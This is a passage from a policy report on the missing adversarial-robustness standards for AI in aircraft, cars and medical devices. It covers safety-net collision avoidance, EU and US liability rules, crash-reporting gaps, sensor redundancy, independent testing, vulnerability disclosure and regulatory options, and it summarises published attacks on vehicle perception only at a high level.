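Collision avoidance shows what it might take to move beyond low-risk functions. A wrong instruction could send an aircraft towards another one, so statistical tests alone are not enough. A new generation of collision avoidance software looks up the best advice in a huge table. Even a version of the horizontal table with about 180 times fewer entries takes up more than 2 GB, but a recent flight management computer has only 512 MB of memory. Engineers have therefore tried to compress the table into neural networks.

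*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) tests a "safety net", a way to do this without losing any correct answers.

1. Engineers train a network to reproduce the table.
2. They run the network on every entry in the table and compare the answers.
3. They store each entry the network gets wrong in a small correction table.
4. In flight, the system looks in the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

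The researchers built simplified horizontal and vertical systems. The horizontal one has 40 networks with 53,792 entries each, or about 2.2 million entries, and the vertical one has nine networks and about 36.5 million entries. In the best designs, the networks got at least 97% of the entries right, so a horizontal network needed at most about 1,600 corrections. The complete horizontal system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table, and the vertical one was more than ten times smaller.

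The combined system is correct for every table entry, which is a much stronger result than a high average score. It is also strong evidence that a neural network can satisfy demanding rules if engineers design the system around those rules. But the guarantee covers only the listed entries. The horizontal table has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, about 9 degrees apart, and a real aircraft's bearing will usually fall between two of them. The horizontal system also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. The tables for the real systems are up to 10,000 times larger.

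The method would be hard to transfer to a car's camera. Each horizontal network receives three numbers, so engineers can list all the combinations on a grid. A small colour picture has 150,528 numbers, and nobody has a table with the right answer for every possible street scene. The safety net also doesn't prevent attacks on the data it receives. If someone transmitted a false position for another aircraft, the system would give the correct advice for an encounter that wasn't happening.

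### What aviation's caution costs

Keeping neural networks out of critical functions also delays benefits. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect machine learning to help helicopter crews find casualties in difficult conditions, detect obstacles, recalculate safe routes and notice failing parts earlier. Christensen and colleagues say that the current collision-avoidance system often produces false alarms, which add to pilots' workload. A better system would help, but limited memory is also delaying it.

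Companies have repeatedly expected approval sooner than the general rules allowed. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that the Swiss company Daedalean hoped to have the first certified cockpit system with machine learning by early 2025. The system uses a camera and a neural network to help pilots see what is around them.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many deaths these delays cause. If an obstacle detector would prevent four deaths a year, for example, a three-year delay would lead to 12 deaths, and it would be worthwhile only if the extra checks prevented more than 12. Bezzecchi and colleagues give no such figures, and their employers would profit from faster approval. Still, delaying a system that warns a pilot about an obstacle is likely to do more harm than delaying one that suggests a more efficient altitude, so a single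 level of caution for all uses would be a mistake. EASA's principle that evidence should be proportionate to risk allows for this difference.

### Three dates for cars, medical devices and aircraft

The table uses the three dates that define the standards gap. In the last column, a requirement counts only if it includes an agreed adversarial test or pass mark.

| Product | General use | First demonstrated attack | Requirement in effect |
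|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with AI cameras | Mid-2010s (uncertain) | 2019 at the latest, on a Tesla | None |
| Medical devices with AI | 1995 for the first device on the FDA's list; later for deep networks (uncertain) | 2018, on research models | None |
| Aircraft with neural networks | Not yet in critical functions; a few minor ones may be in service (uncertain) | Uncertain for aircraft; 2013 for deep networks in general | None; ED-324 due 31 December 2026 |

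The dates for general use are the least certain, because driver assistance and medical software spread gradually and early products often used simpler methods. The attack dates are clearer, and makers of cars and medical devices have had at least seven years since researchers demonstrated attacks on their kind of product. The gap has hardly begun in aviation, because authorities have kept neural networks out of the functions where an attack would do the most harm. Even if ED-324 appears on time, it may not set a pass mark for adversarial robustness.

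The industries also studied the problem at different times. In 2021, the aviation committee published SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which lists the ways existing standards fail to cover machine learning. SAE's report on the challenges of AI in road vehicles, *Artificial Intelligence in Ground Vehicles* (2026), came out five years later, when many cars already relied on AI. Carmakers did have other guidance by then, including ISO/PAS 8800.

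### Would an earlier standard lock in a bad test?

Regulators can have good reason to wait. If a regulator had made the common attacks of 2017 a mandatory test, makers could have passed it with the kind of weak defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018. They would then have built products around the test and had a financial reason to oppose a better one. Replacing the test might have taken years, judging by the UN's cybersecurity rule, which took 49 months to go from adoption to full application.

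The technology can also change while a committee is still writing a standard. ED-324 is due at the end of 2026, and EUROCAE already plans a report for June 2027 on what ED-324 leaves out about reinforcement learning.

But most of the danger comes from fixing the attacks and the pass mark permanently. A standard can instead require makers to state which attackers they considered, test against a current list of attacks and give the results to the authority. A technical group could update the list every year without changing the basic duty. Collingridge's own answer to the dilemma was similar, which was to choose options that are easy to correct later. Authorities can also try a draft on real products before it becomes binding, as the UN task force did in 2019.

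Waiting also causes lock-in, because without a common test, each maker designs its products around its own tests, and those products may stay in use for many years. Requiring makers only to test and report would carry little risk of setting the wrong pass mark, and the EU could have kept that requirement during its delay.

An updated list of attacks is harder to use for cars in the United States, where NHTSA's standards must be objective. The agency would probably need a new rulemaking each time it changed the attacks in a standard. The risk of locking in a bad test is therefore a stronger reason to wait for American cars than for aircraft or medical devices, whose regulators can revise their guidance more easily.

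## What does the gap mean for people who depend on these systems?

People who depend on AI in cars, hospitals and workplaces can't compare products on robustness, and after a failure they may never learn whether somebody caused it. Drivers and clinicians often have to catch the system's mistakes. EU liability rules that take effect on 9 December 2026 will make it easier for some injured people to claim compensation, but claimants will still have to argue about how much robustness they could expect. However, there are few known cases of harm from deliberate attacks, and one large fleet of driverless cars injures far fewer people than human drivers do.

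### Buying without a comparison

A family choosing a car can look up crash-test ratings because a laboratory crashes each model in the same way, but there is no agreed test of how well a car's camera system recognizes altered road signs.

Hospitals have the same problem with software. If one supplier reports that its product reads 92% of altered scans correctly and another reports 80%, the first may have tested its product against a weaker attack. A hospital with its own specialists could run both products through the same test, but a patient has no say in the purchase and may not know that software read the scan.

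Even the ordinary safety of driverless cars is hard to compare across companies. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) presents a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers. Among crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police, the researchers counted 89 involving Waymo vehicles, 50 involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo published its mileage. Companies that don't publish their mileage are unlikely to volunteer the results of adversarial tests, especially poor ones.

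### Drivers and doctors as the last safeguard

Most driving automation sold in cars today requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising can make drivers less attentive and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A deliberate attack is particularly hard for a driver to catch because it can happen where the system has always worked well. If a driver at 100 km/h takes 1.5 seconds to notice that the car is steering into the wrong lane and react, the car travels about 42 metres in that time.

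Doctors face a similar choice between checking the software's results and trusting them. Radiologists lose much of the time the software was meant to save if they examine every scan as thoroughly as they would without it. But if they rely on it, they may miss a tumour that an attacker has hidden from the model, and may later have to explain the mistake.

In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a T-junction in Florida and hit a parked car while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her companion. In August 2025, a Miami jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and awarded about $243 million against the company, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

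The verdict shows that a driver's duty to supervise doesn't always protect the maker, though nobody had attacked the car in this case. An attentive driver whose car misread an altered sign would have a better argument than this driver did, if they could prove what the car had detected.

### A forklift that fails to brake

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe a case in which an experienced warehouse worker drives a forklift with an AI system that should detect an imminent collision and brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, but the system doesn't recognise the person and the emergency brake never engages. The driver brakes just in time. No warning explains the failure, and no record shows whether the fault lay in the sensors, the training data or the AI system itself.

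The case is hypothetical and concerns an ordinary failure, with no attacker. But investigators would need much the same records to find out whether someone had caused the failure on purpose.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Dirty or broken camera | The saved image is dark, blurred or missing |
| Fault in the brake or its controls | The model detected the person, but the forklift didn't brake |
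| Gap in the training data | The image is clear, and the model also misses people in similar images |
| Pattern placed to fool the model | The image is clear, and the model finds the person once investigators remove the pattern from it |

The last test still wouldn't prove intent, because an ordinary logo on a box might happen to have the same effect. Investigators would also need the version of the model running at the time, since an update could change the result.

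Because nobody was hurt, the employer might not report the incident, and the maker might never hear of it. If the driver had reacted more slowly, the most visible facts would have been that a colleague was injured and a person was at the controls. Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, argue that responsibility should lie with those who design, make and deploy the technology. They represent workers' interests, but their argument is strong here because the driver had no way to test the model or discover its weaknesses.

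### What crash and device reports record

US crash reports are the largest public source on failures of automated driving. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For systems that a driver must supervise, companies must report crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, they must also report crashes that lead to a tow-away and most crashes that only damage property.

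Many successful attacks would therefore never appear in the data. If a sticker made a supervised car swerve and dent a parked car, the maker wouldn't have to report the crash unless an airbag inflated. If the driver corrected the steering in time, there would be no crash to report in either type of vehicle.

The order doesn't mention deliberate interference when it lists what triggers a report or which details companies must keep up to date. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, a guide to the data from before the latest amendment, describes fields for the vehicle, its software version, the type of driver and the automation in use, but none of these is for recording an attack. A company could mention an attack in the narrative, a free-text account of the crash. If the crash was serious and the company learned of the attack later, it would have to update the narrative.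 But it can ask NHTSA to keep parts of the narrative confidential, so outside researchers might not see the explanation.

Narratives are also slow to search. For *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS findings, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then read the narratives to decide, among other things, whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They call this method unsustainable as fleets grow. Searching for attacks would take similar work and would find only those the company had noticed. NHTSA reports that some companies have also made the more basic mistake of confusing automated driving systems with driver assistance.

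Medical reports depend even more on someone suspecting the device. In the United States, makers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and hospitals have reporting duties too. The reports include a description of the event and codes for the type of problem, including computer security problems. But if an altered scan hides a tumour, doctors may not find the cancer until a year later, and they may treat it as an ordinary missed diagnosis. Even if they suspect the software, they may see no reason to choose a security code when nobody has broken into the hospital's network.

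Both systems therefore let people describe an attack, but someone must first recognise it. A separate question about suspicious signs, markings or files could prompt people to check, though it wouldn't recover evidence nobody saved.

### Compensation under the EU's new rules

The EU is replacing its 1985 product liability rules with the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. As corrected in May 2026, it applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products, including most cars now on the road.

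The directive counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Several of the directive's provisions help victims of an attack. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, and the directive's introduction, published by the Council of the EU, states that a cybersecurity vulnerability can itself make a product defective. If an attacker exploits the defect, the maker still owes the victim full compensation. A carmaker therefore couldn't reduce its liability by blaming whoever put the sticker on the sign. It could pay less if the injured person had negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

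Under the directive, a court can also order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible. If the maker refuses, or if the product lacks a legally required means of recording its operation, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes the case too difficult to prove, the claimant may only have to show that a defect was likely. The Council of the EU text gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The maker can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

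Makers still have a state-of-the-art defence, under which they aren't liable if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the company itself knew. Researchers published attacks on deep networks in 2013, so a maker could hardly argue that nobody could have known a camera model can be fooled.

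The period covered by this defence includes the time when the maker still controls the product, for example because it can update the software. A carmaker could therefore have to respond to an attack published after the car was sold. Member states may also keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of product.

The missing standard matters most for a different presumption, under which a court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. This is easy to show when the requirement contains a test that the product failed. It is much harder when the requirement is only to be "appropriately" robust, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The claimant would have to argue from what the public can expect. That argument looks strong for a car that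 ignores a STOP sign with a few stickers on it, but a court may find it harder to decide how well a scanner should resist changes that no doctor could see.

A future standard wouldn't remove a maker's liability either. Under the directive, a maker is excused for a defect only if complying with the law is what caused it. A company that followed a weak voluntary standard could cite it as evidence of reasonable safety, but a court could still find the product defective.

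These rules would apply to the forklift case if the machine were new. In the original version, the colleague is unharmed and would normally have no claim, because the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data.

If the forklift had hit the colleague, a court would have to consider that the brake's whole purpose was to prevent such harm. A mistake by the driver wouldn't reduce what the maker owed the colleague. The maker couldn't rely on a printed warning to stay alert, because warnings don't make a defective product safe and a lapse of concentration is foreseeable. The court would presume a defect from the missing record only if the law required the forklift to keep such a record. For AI in machinery, that requirement may depend on rules the Commission has until August 2028 to complete. Without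 the requirement, the colleague would have to persuade the court that the case was too difficult to prove in the usual way and that a defect was likely.

### Suing without a standard in the United States

American product claims mostly follow state law, so the details vary. In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the maker failed to take reasonable care. Courts generally accept an industry standard as evidence of what reasonable care is, so a maker who ignored the standard is in a weak position. Following it gives the maker a good argument but doesn't guarantee a win.

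Without a standard, the maker can point out that nobody else in the industry did more. A federal appeals court rejected this kind of argument in 1932, in the case of the tug *T.J. Hooper*. The crews of two tugs had no working radios, so they missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available safety device. A claimant could similarly argue that carmakers should have tested for altered signs, even if none did.

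The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later proposed a formula for reasonable care. A company should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose better protection against altered signs costs $20 per car and would prevent a crash that causes a loss of $5 million. It is worthwhile if the chance of that crash over the car's life is more than 20/5,000,000, or one in 250,000. Nobody knows whether the real chance is higher or lower. The lack of incident data therefore makes it harder to prove negligence, although a claimant could still win if the precaution was very cheap.

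In many states, a claimant can also argue that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, and test results from competing products would help support that argument. When Ningfei Wang's team attacked commercial cars, both successful attacks were on the same model. If a similar attack caused a crash, the victim's lawyers could use the other cars as evidence that a safer design was practical. The maker would probably reply that the attacker's crime was the real cause of the harm. American courts often ask whether the crime was foreseeable, and published demonstrations would help the claimant show that it was.

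Meeting federal requirements doesn't always protect a manufacturer from lawsuits. Complying with a federal vehicle safety standard does not by itself exempt a company from common-law claims. For medical devices, the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the strictest form of FDA approval blocks many state-law claims. But most AI devices on the FDA's list went through the 510(k) procedure, which usually leaves patients free to sue.

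The claimant still needs evidence. In the Florida case, Tesla said it couldn't find important data from the crash, but an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. Most people with smaller claims couldn't afford such work. No comparable verdict about an AI device that misread a scan has become widely known, so similar arguments by patients remain largely untested.

### Few known attacks

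Perhaps almost nobody attacks these systems. Someone who wants to cause a crash can remove a STOP sign, which needs no knowledge of AI and endangers every car on the road. Medical fraud offers a clearer motive, but a clinic could falsify a bill without altering an image.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence of rarity, however, if investigators seldom recognise an attack. If they recognise a share d of attacks, and N attacks have taken place, the chance that none of them becomes known is

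(1 − d)ᴺ

If investigators recognise half of all attacks, there is only a 3% chance that five attacks would all go unrecognised. If they recognise one in 100, there is a 5% chance that even 300 attacks would all go unrecognised. The real recognition rate is unknown, but the narrow reporting rules and missing records suggest it is low for attacks that cause little damage. Investigators would probably look much more closely at an attack that killed several people.

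### Waymo's crash record

Delaying a system until a robustness standard exists can also injure people, if the system is safer than what it replaces. The best evidence is Waymo's own analysis, which compares 271.3 million miles driven by its driverless taxis through June 2026 with human driving in the same cities. The taxis had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%.

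Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes its data and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. It raises the human crash rate to account for injury crashes that people don't report to the police, an estimated 32% of the total. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the correction doesn't explain most of the difference. Teoh and colleagues used a different method on about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes, but they also relied on Waymo's mileage figures.

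Both comparisons exclude freeways and include human drivers who were drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo also accepts that the crash record is not enough to determine whether its cars are "safe enough", and it uses a separate safety case to assess that.

Human drivers, crashing at the average rate, would have had about 841 more injury crashes over the same miles. Attacks would have had to cause an extra 3.1 injury crashes per million miles to cancel out this benefit, more than four times the fleet's total rate from all causes. Any attacks that injured people in crashes with these cars are already counted in the fleet's 182 injury crashes. For this fleet and period, the benefit was therefore much larger than any harm from attacks could have been.

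The average is of little use for predicting future attacks. Ordinary crashes happen at a fairly steady rate, so the record over 271 million miles is a good guide to the next million. But attacks could suddenly become common, however good the record had been, if someone published a method that worked on the whole fleet.

Waymo's results also don't apply to every car with a camera. Analysts have pointed out that the fleet uses only roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A stored map could show where a STOP sign should be even if an attacker has hidden it from the camera. Many ordinary cars lack this protection, and those with driver assistance also depend on a person who may not be paying attention. The makers of these cars, and of medical AI, would need separate evidence of a benefit.

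The evidence is strong enough to justify keeping Waymo's cars on the road while the standards are unfinished. But the company's good crash record is not a reason to delay testing its software against attacks, because it can run those tests without stopping the service.

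## What can protect users before a standard exists?

Makers, authorities and buyers can reduce the danger from attacks without waiting for a standard. In simulations, the most effective protection against one common attack was a backup that didn't rely on the attacked sensor. Safety cases, independent tests, bug bounties and purchasing conditions can show whether a product has such a backup, but only if someone asks about deliberate attacks.

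### An emergency brake with one sensor or two

Take a car whose emergency brake relies on a camera, and an attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian from it. If attacks defeat the camera 10% of the time, the brake fails in 10% of attacks. The maker then adds a radar, which attacks also defeat 10% of the time, and the brake now engages if either sensor detects the pedestrian. It fails only if both miss:

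P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(radar misses when the camera misses)

If the camera and radar each miss 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the brake fails in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of attacks. If every attack that defeats the camera also defeats the radar, the brake fails in 0.10 × 1 = 10% of attacks, and the radar adds no protection. If half of the attacks that defeat the camera also defeat the radar, the brake fails in 5%.

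A maker who reports only how often each sensor fails hasn't shown how safe the brake is. An average failure rate over many kinds of attack can also mislead, because an attacker who knows about the radar will look for a method that defeats both sensors.

The second sensor can make things worse if the attacker wants the car to brake for something that isn't there. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues made a Tesla stop in the road by showing a stop sign on a digital billboard for an eighth of a second. They suspect the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, acting on the camera even if its other sensors detect nothing. The table shows how the rule for combining the sensors changes the result when attacks fool each sensor 10% of the time.

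| The brake engages if | Car fails to brake for a hidden pedestrian | Car brakes for a false pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| The camera detects a pedestrian | 10% | 10% |
| Either sensor does, with independent failures | 1% | 19% |
| Both sensors do, with independent failures | 19% | 1% |
| Either or both do, with fully shared failures | 10% | 10% |

A carmaker could reduce this trade-off by having the car slow down and warn the driver when the sensors disagree, and brake fully when they agree or a collision is very close.

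Independence is hard to achieve in practice. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five research systems that combine a camera with radar. They degraded one sensor's data at a time, either by blurring or distorting the images or by corrupting the radar data. In one system, strong motion blur reduced the precision of object detection by about 25%, while removing 70% of the radar points reduced it by only 3%. In another, which estimates distances, the same blur multiplied the average error by five.

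This is because these systems rely mostly on the camera. Those that detect objects commonly look for them in the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match. If the system doesn't find the pedestrian in the image, it may discard the radar evidence too. With that design, the example brake could fail in nearly 10% of attacks even though nobody attacked the radar. A brake that processes the radar data separately avoids this problem.

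One object can also defeat several sensors. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) presents a 3D-printed object that a driving system fails to detect with either its camera or its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey, describes a type of object that can hide a vehicle from camera, lidar and radar together. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a few examined combined sensors and that tests in real conditions were limited. Little is known about how often the radar in cars on the road also misses an object when the camera misses it.

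### Emergency brakes, drivers and simple rules

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), Chen, Xiao and colleagues measured how much different safeguards help. They ran OpenPilot, software that people can add to more than 300 car models, in a driving simulator. They fed it the errors that altered pictures had caused in earlier studies, rather than the pictures themselves. One attack falsified the distance to the car ahead, another the steering, and a third did both. Without safeguards, every run ended in an accident. The table gives the share of accidents that each safeguard prevented.

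| Safeguard | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake using the attacked camera data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency brake using independent data | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and rule-based check | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, rule-based check and independent brake | 100% | 53% | 52% |

The first column strongly supports using an independent source of data, but 100% is a best case because the researchers assumed that the attacker couldn't influence that source. The other columns show that a backup protects only against the failures it was built for. A brake can't steer, so it prevented fewer than half of the steering accidents even with perfect data.

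A rule-based check blocks commands outside a fixed range, such as acceleration above 2 metres per second squared. Makers can add one cheaply and test it thoroughly, because it contains no neural network. But it won't block a wrong command within that range, such as one that makes a car accelerate gently towards a pedestrian.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but all three safeguards together prevented only 52%. Chen and colleagues blame the emergency brake, which had priority over the driver. Their figures suggest that the rule-based check was at least as much to blame, because adding the brake to the driver and the check raised the rate from 38% to 52%. Either way, a maker has to test the safeguards together as well as individually.

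The simulations used six traffic situations and a driver who followed fixed rules, so the percentages won't be exactly the same on real roads. An approval authority could still require makers to repeat the most important comparison by testing the backup first with the attacked data and then with its own data.

### Limits on where a system may operate

An authority or an operator can restrict a system to certain roads, speeds or weather. The simulations offer some support for restrictions based on weather, such as a ban on automated steering in icy conditions. On a road with a quarter of the normal grip, roughly that of ice, the safeguards prevented only 18% of the accidents from false steering, compared with 47% on a dry road. In rain-like conditions with half the normal grip, they worked about as well as on a dry road.

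Restricting self-driving cars to good weather does little to protect users from altered stop signs. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes simulated drives in which an altered stop sign combined with sun glare or fog made a car's perception unsafe. The altered sign alone had the same effect, so an attacker can wait for good weather.

Limits are more useful when they keep attackers away. If a driverless truck operates only in a fenced port, few strangers can put up a false sign along its route, and port staff can inspect the signs every morning. Similarly, a hospital can accept scans only from its own machines. Such limits protect against outsiders, but not against an employee or a clinic that profits from altering its own images. They also make the product less useful, so the operator will be under pressure to relax them before anyone has new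 evidence.

### Safety cases that cover attackers

The UN's new driving rules already require a safety case, so an approval authority could refuse one that ignores deliberate attack. A hospital or a fleet could ask for the same document in a contract. For the emergency brake, the maker would have to

- name the attackers it considered and the ones it left out, with reasons
- report how often each sensor failed under attack, and how often both failed together
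- show what the car does when the sensors disagree
- state which new finding would make it withdraw the claim that the brake is safe.

The last item matters because researchers keep publishing new attacks. If the case relies on the claim that no single object can hide a person from both sensors, and a research group then demonstrates one that can, the maker has to reopen the case.

This measure needs no agreed test, so authorities could introduce it quickly. As with the UN rules, though, the maker may leave out an attack and the authority may not notice. An authority could therefore give part of the review to specialists whose only task is to find missing attacks. There is little evidence yet on how well such reviews work for AI models.

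### Independent tests before sale and after updates

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their safety ratings, has shown that a test body can start testing for robustness without waiting for a law. Its tests used to reward cars tuned to a few exact situations, and some of those cars did worse when the situations changed slightly. Palao, Schram and colleagues describe the new approach, which took three years to develop, in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*. In the tests for frontal and lane-departure collisions, about 80% of the points are for a standard range of conditions, 10% for harder speeds and positions, and 10% for added difficulties. A working draft listed low sun, dark clothing and roadside clutter as added difficulties.

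A carmaker first predicts how its car will perform under difficulties that affect how the car decides and reacts. Euro NCAP then picks one of these difficulties at random for each scenario and checks the prediction on the track. The maker can't prepare for one known test, and it may lose points if its prediction is exaggerated.

The parts of the programme that Palao and colleagues describe cover natural variation, not attacks, but the same method could include tests with altered signs on a closed track. Testers will already be checking on public roads whether cars know the correct speed limit, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026).

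Random checks have limits. If a car has trouble with one of ten possible alterations and the tester picks one at random, there is a 90% chance of missing the weakness. Five independent picks would still miss it 59% of the time. A car could also fail every altered sign and still get a good rating, because the test counts for only a tenth of the points. Euro NCAP is voluntary, so although a poor result can embarrass a maker, it can't keep a car off the road.

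Tests also go out of date when the software changes. Repeating a full track programme after every update would be too slow and expensive, so a more practical rule is to rerun a fixed set of attacks automatically on each new version, and to send the car back to an independent team when the perception model changes or the results get worse. The independent team should keep some of its attacks secret so makers can't train for them.

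### CSET's proposal for public test facilities

Small companies and most hospitals can't afford such a team. CSET recommended that governments "move beyond standards-writing toward providing test beds or enabling audits" for the security of AI models, a remedy that most participants at the July 2022 workshop supported. A test facility can run attacks on a company's particular model and report the results, whereas a general standard can hardly specify how to verify that model.

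The US government already runs a similar program for face recognition, an ongoing, voluntary test that developers can use to look for bias. A facility for testing emergency brakes could have a track, a collection of altered signs and clothing, and staff who design new attacks. One for medical software could keep scans that no maker has used for training. Governments could start with a few dangerous uses, which would cost less than covering all of AI.

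The proposal's main advantage is that the same testers would examine every product, so the results would be comparable from the start. But a voluntary facility mostly attracts makers who expect to do well, and a maker could hide a poor result. A government could address this by buying only tested products, or by letting the facility buy products and test them without the maker's consent. The facility would also need steady funding to keep up with new attacks.

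### Disclosure of vulnerabilities and rewards

Outside researchers can find weaknesses that makers miss, but their findings protect users only if makers listen. Nassi and colleagues emailed Tesla and the camera supplier Mobileye several times about the billboard attack between May and October 2019. Mobileye told them that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw", because its system had seen a picture of a sign and reported a sign, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images*. That answer is fair by the usual definition of a software bug, but a sudden stop can endanger the person in the car behind whether or not a bug caused it.

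Many AI companies don't say whether they accept reports of adversarial weaknesses. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public way to report a weakness and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Only five policies mentioned adversarial examples, and four of those accepted reports about them. Companies that excluded some AI weaknesses said that the behaviour was expected, had no proven effect on security, couldn't be reproduced reliably or couldn't be fixed. The sample consists mainly of software companies, so carmakers and device makers may do better or worse.

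Reward programs can also undervalue attacks that work only some of the time. According to Tesla's *Product Security*, the company won't take legal action against researchers who report flaws responsibly. But its terms on Bugcrowd allow it to pay less if an attack is unreliable or needs unusual conditions. That is sensible for ordinary hacking, but a sticker that fools a car only once in 20 approaches could still cause an accident within the hour on a busy road.

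Researchers who get no answer from a manufacturer can turn to a mediator such as ASRG, an automotive security group that checks reports, contacts the manufacturer and can assign official vulnerability numbers. A numbered entry makes a weakness harder to ignore, but it doesn't force a repair, and the public may never hear of a repair if there is one. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* informed the makers of all four cars it tested, which lets them act but doesn't tell owners whether they did. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) notes that disclosure usually goes smoothly, but a company may reject a report and deal with the problem quietly.

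A regulator could fix the most basic problem by defining any wrong output that occurs under attack and affects safety as a vulnerability, whatever its cause. Makers would then have to accept reports of such outputs, assess them and answer by a deadline. Deciding when to publish would still be difficult, because researchers normally keep a weakness secret until a patch is ready, and a patch for an AI model may take a long time or never arrive. In the meantime, the maker could restrict where the system operates or switch the affected function off.

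### Conditions set by hospitals and fleets

Large buyers can set robustness requirements in their contracts without new legislation. A hospital group buying software for reading X-rays could have every bidder's product tested against the same attacks on the same scans, and publish the pass mark in the tender. The contract could require the supplier to repeat the test after each update, report known attacks within a set number of days and keep the records that investigators would need. A taxi company could set the same terms when it buys cars, and insurers could offer lower premiums to buyers that do this.

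This works only if the buyer is important to the supplier. A single clinic will probably have to accept the supplier's usual contract. If each hospital writes its own test, suppliers have to run dozens of slightly different ones, and nobody can combine the results. A shared clause for all public hospitals in a country would solve both problems. The staff who write it would still need to know which attacks are realistic, and only the supplier may have that knowledge.

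### Permit, permit with conditions, or forbid

While these measures are still patchy, an authority has to decide whether to permit products and monitor the results, permit them with conditions, or forbid them until a standard exists.

The best argument for permitting deployment and monitoring the results is that delaying some systems can lead to more injuries than attacks have caused. Waymo's crash record supports this argument. The policy suits functions whose failures are visible, minor and easy to reverse, such as a parking aid that beeps while the driver looks around. It suits a cancer detector badly, because monitoring can't correct attacks that nobody recognises.

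Conditional permission lets people benefit from a system while the authority learns about its weaknesses. The conditions for the emergency brake might be a radar independent of the camera, an attack test after each update, stored sensor data and a channel for outside reports. The authority can tighten the conditions after a new attack and relax them if they prove useless. In the EU, common specifications could make some conditions uniform. This approach suits most cars and diagnostic software, which offer large benefits but can kill. It fails if the authority lacks the staff to check compliance, because the conditions then become paperwork, which small companies may find hardest to afford.

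A ban on deploying a system until a standard exists is most justified where a single attack could kill many people before anyone can intervene. Such a ban would suit an AI system that sets doses of a dangerous drug with no independent limit. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to impose the ban before the system is in general use, since a widely used technology is harder to control. A ban also gives makers a reason to help finish the standard, as in aviation. But users lose all the system's benefits while the ban lasts, and the standard that ends it may be weak.

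The choice should depend on the function, because one product can contain all three kinds. A car may have a parking aid that needs only monitoring, an emergency brake that should be permitted with conditions, and a driverless motorway mode that isn't ready for sale. A maker can also move a function into a less strict group by changing the design. If a simple device caps the dose, one wrong output from the drug system can no longer kill, and permission with conditions becomes reasonable.

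### From test records to a standard

Conditions produce evidence, and a committee could use it to write a standard if makers record it in the same way. "No successful attacks" is almost worthless by itself. After ten failed attempts, the same attack could still work up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. A comparable record would need to include

- the version of the model, the hardware, and whether the test covered single pictures or the whole vehicle
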